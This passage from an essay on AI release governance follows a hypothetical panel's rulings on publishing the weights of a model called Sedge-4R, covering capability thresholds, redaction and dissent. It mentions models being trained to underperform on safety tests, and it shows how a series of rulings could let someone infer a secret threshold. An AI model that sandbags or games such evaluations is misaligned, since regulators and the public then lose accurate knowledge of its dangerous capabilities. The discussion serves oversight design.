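the refusal on 15 January, when it has new comparison scores, or earlier if Lowmoor or the outside reviewer presents important new evidence. Before that date, Lowmoor may apply again once with a changed model.

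In her first draft, the dissenting member named a company whose unpublished model was already nearly as capable as Sedge-4. That was her best evidence, but publishing it would have told thieves about another target. The published dissent keeps her argument and leaves out the company.

Choosing the review date also takes judgement. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a refusal based on marginal risk may soon be outdated. But a review after four and a half months doesn't have to end in approval. If dangerous open models have appeared by then, the overall danger would be greater, even though Sedge-4 would add less to it.

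An outside reviewer then adds a statement, which the panel may change only to remove hazardous information. The statement covers omissions as well as the questions METR asks about redactions.

> The reviewer read the whole annex and questioned both laboratories. She agrees that the evidence supports the refusal and that the public findings describe that evidence fairly. None of her disagreements with the panel depend on withheld material. She would have published the number of test questions in each area, which she considers harmless. The panel disagreed because it uses the same tests for other models. She asked for the laboratories' earlier work for Lowmoor, but Lowmoor did not provide it.

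The last sentence is unwelcome for everyone, but a reader deciding how far to trust the laboratories needs it.

### The conditional approval

Lowmoor removes some biology material from the model's training data and applies again with the new version, Sedge-4R. The biology score falls to 54, with a range of 49 to 59, and the other scores don't change. The top of the range is now one point below the threshold, so the model passes.

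| Area | Internal sentence | Public sentence | Closed annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | "Sedge-4R scored 54 (49–59), so the top of its range is one point below the threshold. Most of its remaining ability is in one skill." | "Allowing for uncertainty, Sedge-4R was below the threshold in both weapons areas, and it did less well than a typical specialist." | The margin, the remaining skill, what Lowmoor removed, and attempts to restore it |
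| **Chemical weapons** | "Sedge-4R scored 48 (43–53), well below the threshold." | The same sentence as for biological weapons | Scores, questions and any weaknesses found |
| **Cyberattacks** | "Sedge-4R scored 67 (62–72) and may have reached the threshold, but the best open model scored 66." | "Sedge-4R may have reached the threshold for cyberattacks. The panel accepts this because open models were already about as capable." | Scores, questions, and the tasks on which it did best |
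| **Large-scale deception** | "Sedge-4R scored 41 (35–47), below the threshold of 50 and close to the best open model." | "Sedge-4R was below the threshold for large-scale deception and about as capable as open models." | Scores, questions and any weaknesses found |
| **Acting without human control** | "Sedge-4R scored 22 (15–29), far below specialists and close to the best open model." | "Sedge-4R was below the threshold for acting without human control, and far less capable than specialists." | Scores, questions and any weaknesses found |

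This ruling states the finding on cyberattacks more openly than the refusal did. The finding didn't affect the outcome of the refusal, but now the panel is permitting the release of a model that may have reached a threshold. The public is entitled to know that, and companies defending their networks need to know it. The sentence tells attackers little that they couldn't learn by downloading the model.

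The finding on weapons still covers both areas together. If the panel wrote that Lowmoor had removed biological material from the training data, a reader who compared the two rulings would learn why the panel had refused Sedge-4 and what someone seeking to misuse the model might try to put back. The ruling therefore refers only to "changes to the training data". Lowmoor has to agree not to describe the changes more precisely, because doing so would reveal what the ruling withholds.

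Most of the refusal's wording about the standard, the panel and the benefits can stay. These parts change:

> On 20 November the panel approved publication of the weights of Sedge-4R, on conditions. Lowmoor had changed the training data after the panel refused Sedge-4. Supervised access would be safer than publication but would reach fewer people, and the panel does not think the extra safety justifies that loss, since the model would add little to what people can do with open models. Lowmoor must first run the model only on its own servers for 60 days while the laboratories continue testing, and may publish the weights only if the panel then confirms every finding in this ruling. It must publish exactly the files whose hash appears below, and must not publish the earlier version or a detailed account of the changes. Two members would have refused publication because they think the laboratories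 had too little time to establish how far a determined user could undo the changes. The majority shares this concern and added the 60 days of testing because of it. The panel is withholding an annex of about 80 pages, including some evidence that supports the dissent. About 60 pages contain test questions, scores and the laboratories' attempts to undo the changes, all of which would help someone misuse the published model. About 15 are commercially confidential, and the rest identify testers. An outside reviewer read the whole annex. She considers the approval reasonable but close, and agrees that the public text describes the dissenters' concern fairly. She will see the results of the further tests and report again before Lowmoor publishes the weights. The panel will report on known misuse on 20 May. It cannot recall the weights, but it may change its standard for later models or warn people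 who need to protect themselves.

The members' original dissent was more alarming. They pointed out that the biology range stopped one point short of the threshold and that the score was still rising when the laboratories ran out of time. Publishing this would have encouraged people to continue where the laboratories had stopped. The edited dissent keeps the objection, and readers can tell from the reviewer's word "close" that it has a real basis. Even that word reveals a little, and the panel has to weigh this against leaving the public with a false impression of confidence.

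All the important conditions take effect before publication, while Lowmoor still controls the model. If the panel requires 60 days of testing in every approval, that condition won't reveal that this case was close.

Lowmoor might object that it hasn't really been given approval. If the model's biology score rises by one point during the further testing, the score's range will reach the threshold, though the model will still lead the best open model by only three points. Under the panel's rule, the model would pass on marginal risk, but the published finding that it was below the threshold would be wrong. The panel would have to issue a corrected ruling before publication, and readers could decide whether they still agreed.

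### What a series of rulings gives away

One ruling may reveal little about a threshold, but several together can reveal it quite precisely. Suppose the panel had published its exact biology scores, so readers knew that it refused a model with 66 and approved one with 54. If scores are whole numbers and every range extends five points either side, the lowest score whose range reaches the threshold must be between 55 and 66, which leaves 12 possibilities. If the panel then refuses a model with 60 on biology grounds, six possibilities remain, and if it refuses another with 57 on the same grounds, three remain. The correct one is 55, because the top of its range is exactly 60, the threshold.

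Withholding the scores only slows this down. Anyone can test the models that the panel approves, and the strongest of them gives a rough idea of what the panel tolerates. Developers also know how their own refused models perform. A developer that kept submitting slightly weaker versions could find the threshold almost exactly, which is why the refusal allowed Lowmoor only one new application before the review.

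Because Sedge-4R passed on cyberattacks, a reader could also wrongly conclude that the threshold there is higher than its score. The public finding prevents this mistake by giving the actual reason the model passed, which is that open models were already as capable.

The panel may not need to try very hard to keep the number secret. A score on a secret test is of little use to someone making a weapon. The greater danger is that developers will aim just below the threshold or train their models to do badly on the test. But METR wanted OpenAI's thresholds open to outside scrutiny, and suggested that a developer could update them regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation. As a compromise, the panel in this example describes the thresholds in words, gives the numbers to its reviewer in advance, and replaces some of the test questions each year. It should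 also assume that somebody will eventually work out the numbers, and choose thresholds that would still be useful if everyone knew them.

### Signs of a bad ruling

A reader who can't see the annex can still look for these problems:

- The ruling reports tests only on the version the developer wants to publish. The gpt-oss model's score of about zero on the biological threat questions shows how misleading that can be.
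- It calls the model "below expert level" without describing the experts or their results.
- It doesn't explain how it chose the open models for comparison, or it compares the model only with closed ones.
- It treats each release as a small step and never mentions how far open models have advanced in total.
- It gives a score without any uncertainty, or assumes that every uncertain result would have favoured the outcome.
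- The panel set or changed the threshold after seeing the results.
- An important condition depends on the developer controlling copies that it no longer holds.
- The reviewer checked the test method but had no right to comment on the decision.

Some of these have innocent explanations. For example, a panel may have no access to a rival's model or no time to test more specialists. It should then admit this in the ruling and explain why the evidence was still enough. If it wasn't, the panel can postpone its decision on the weights.
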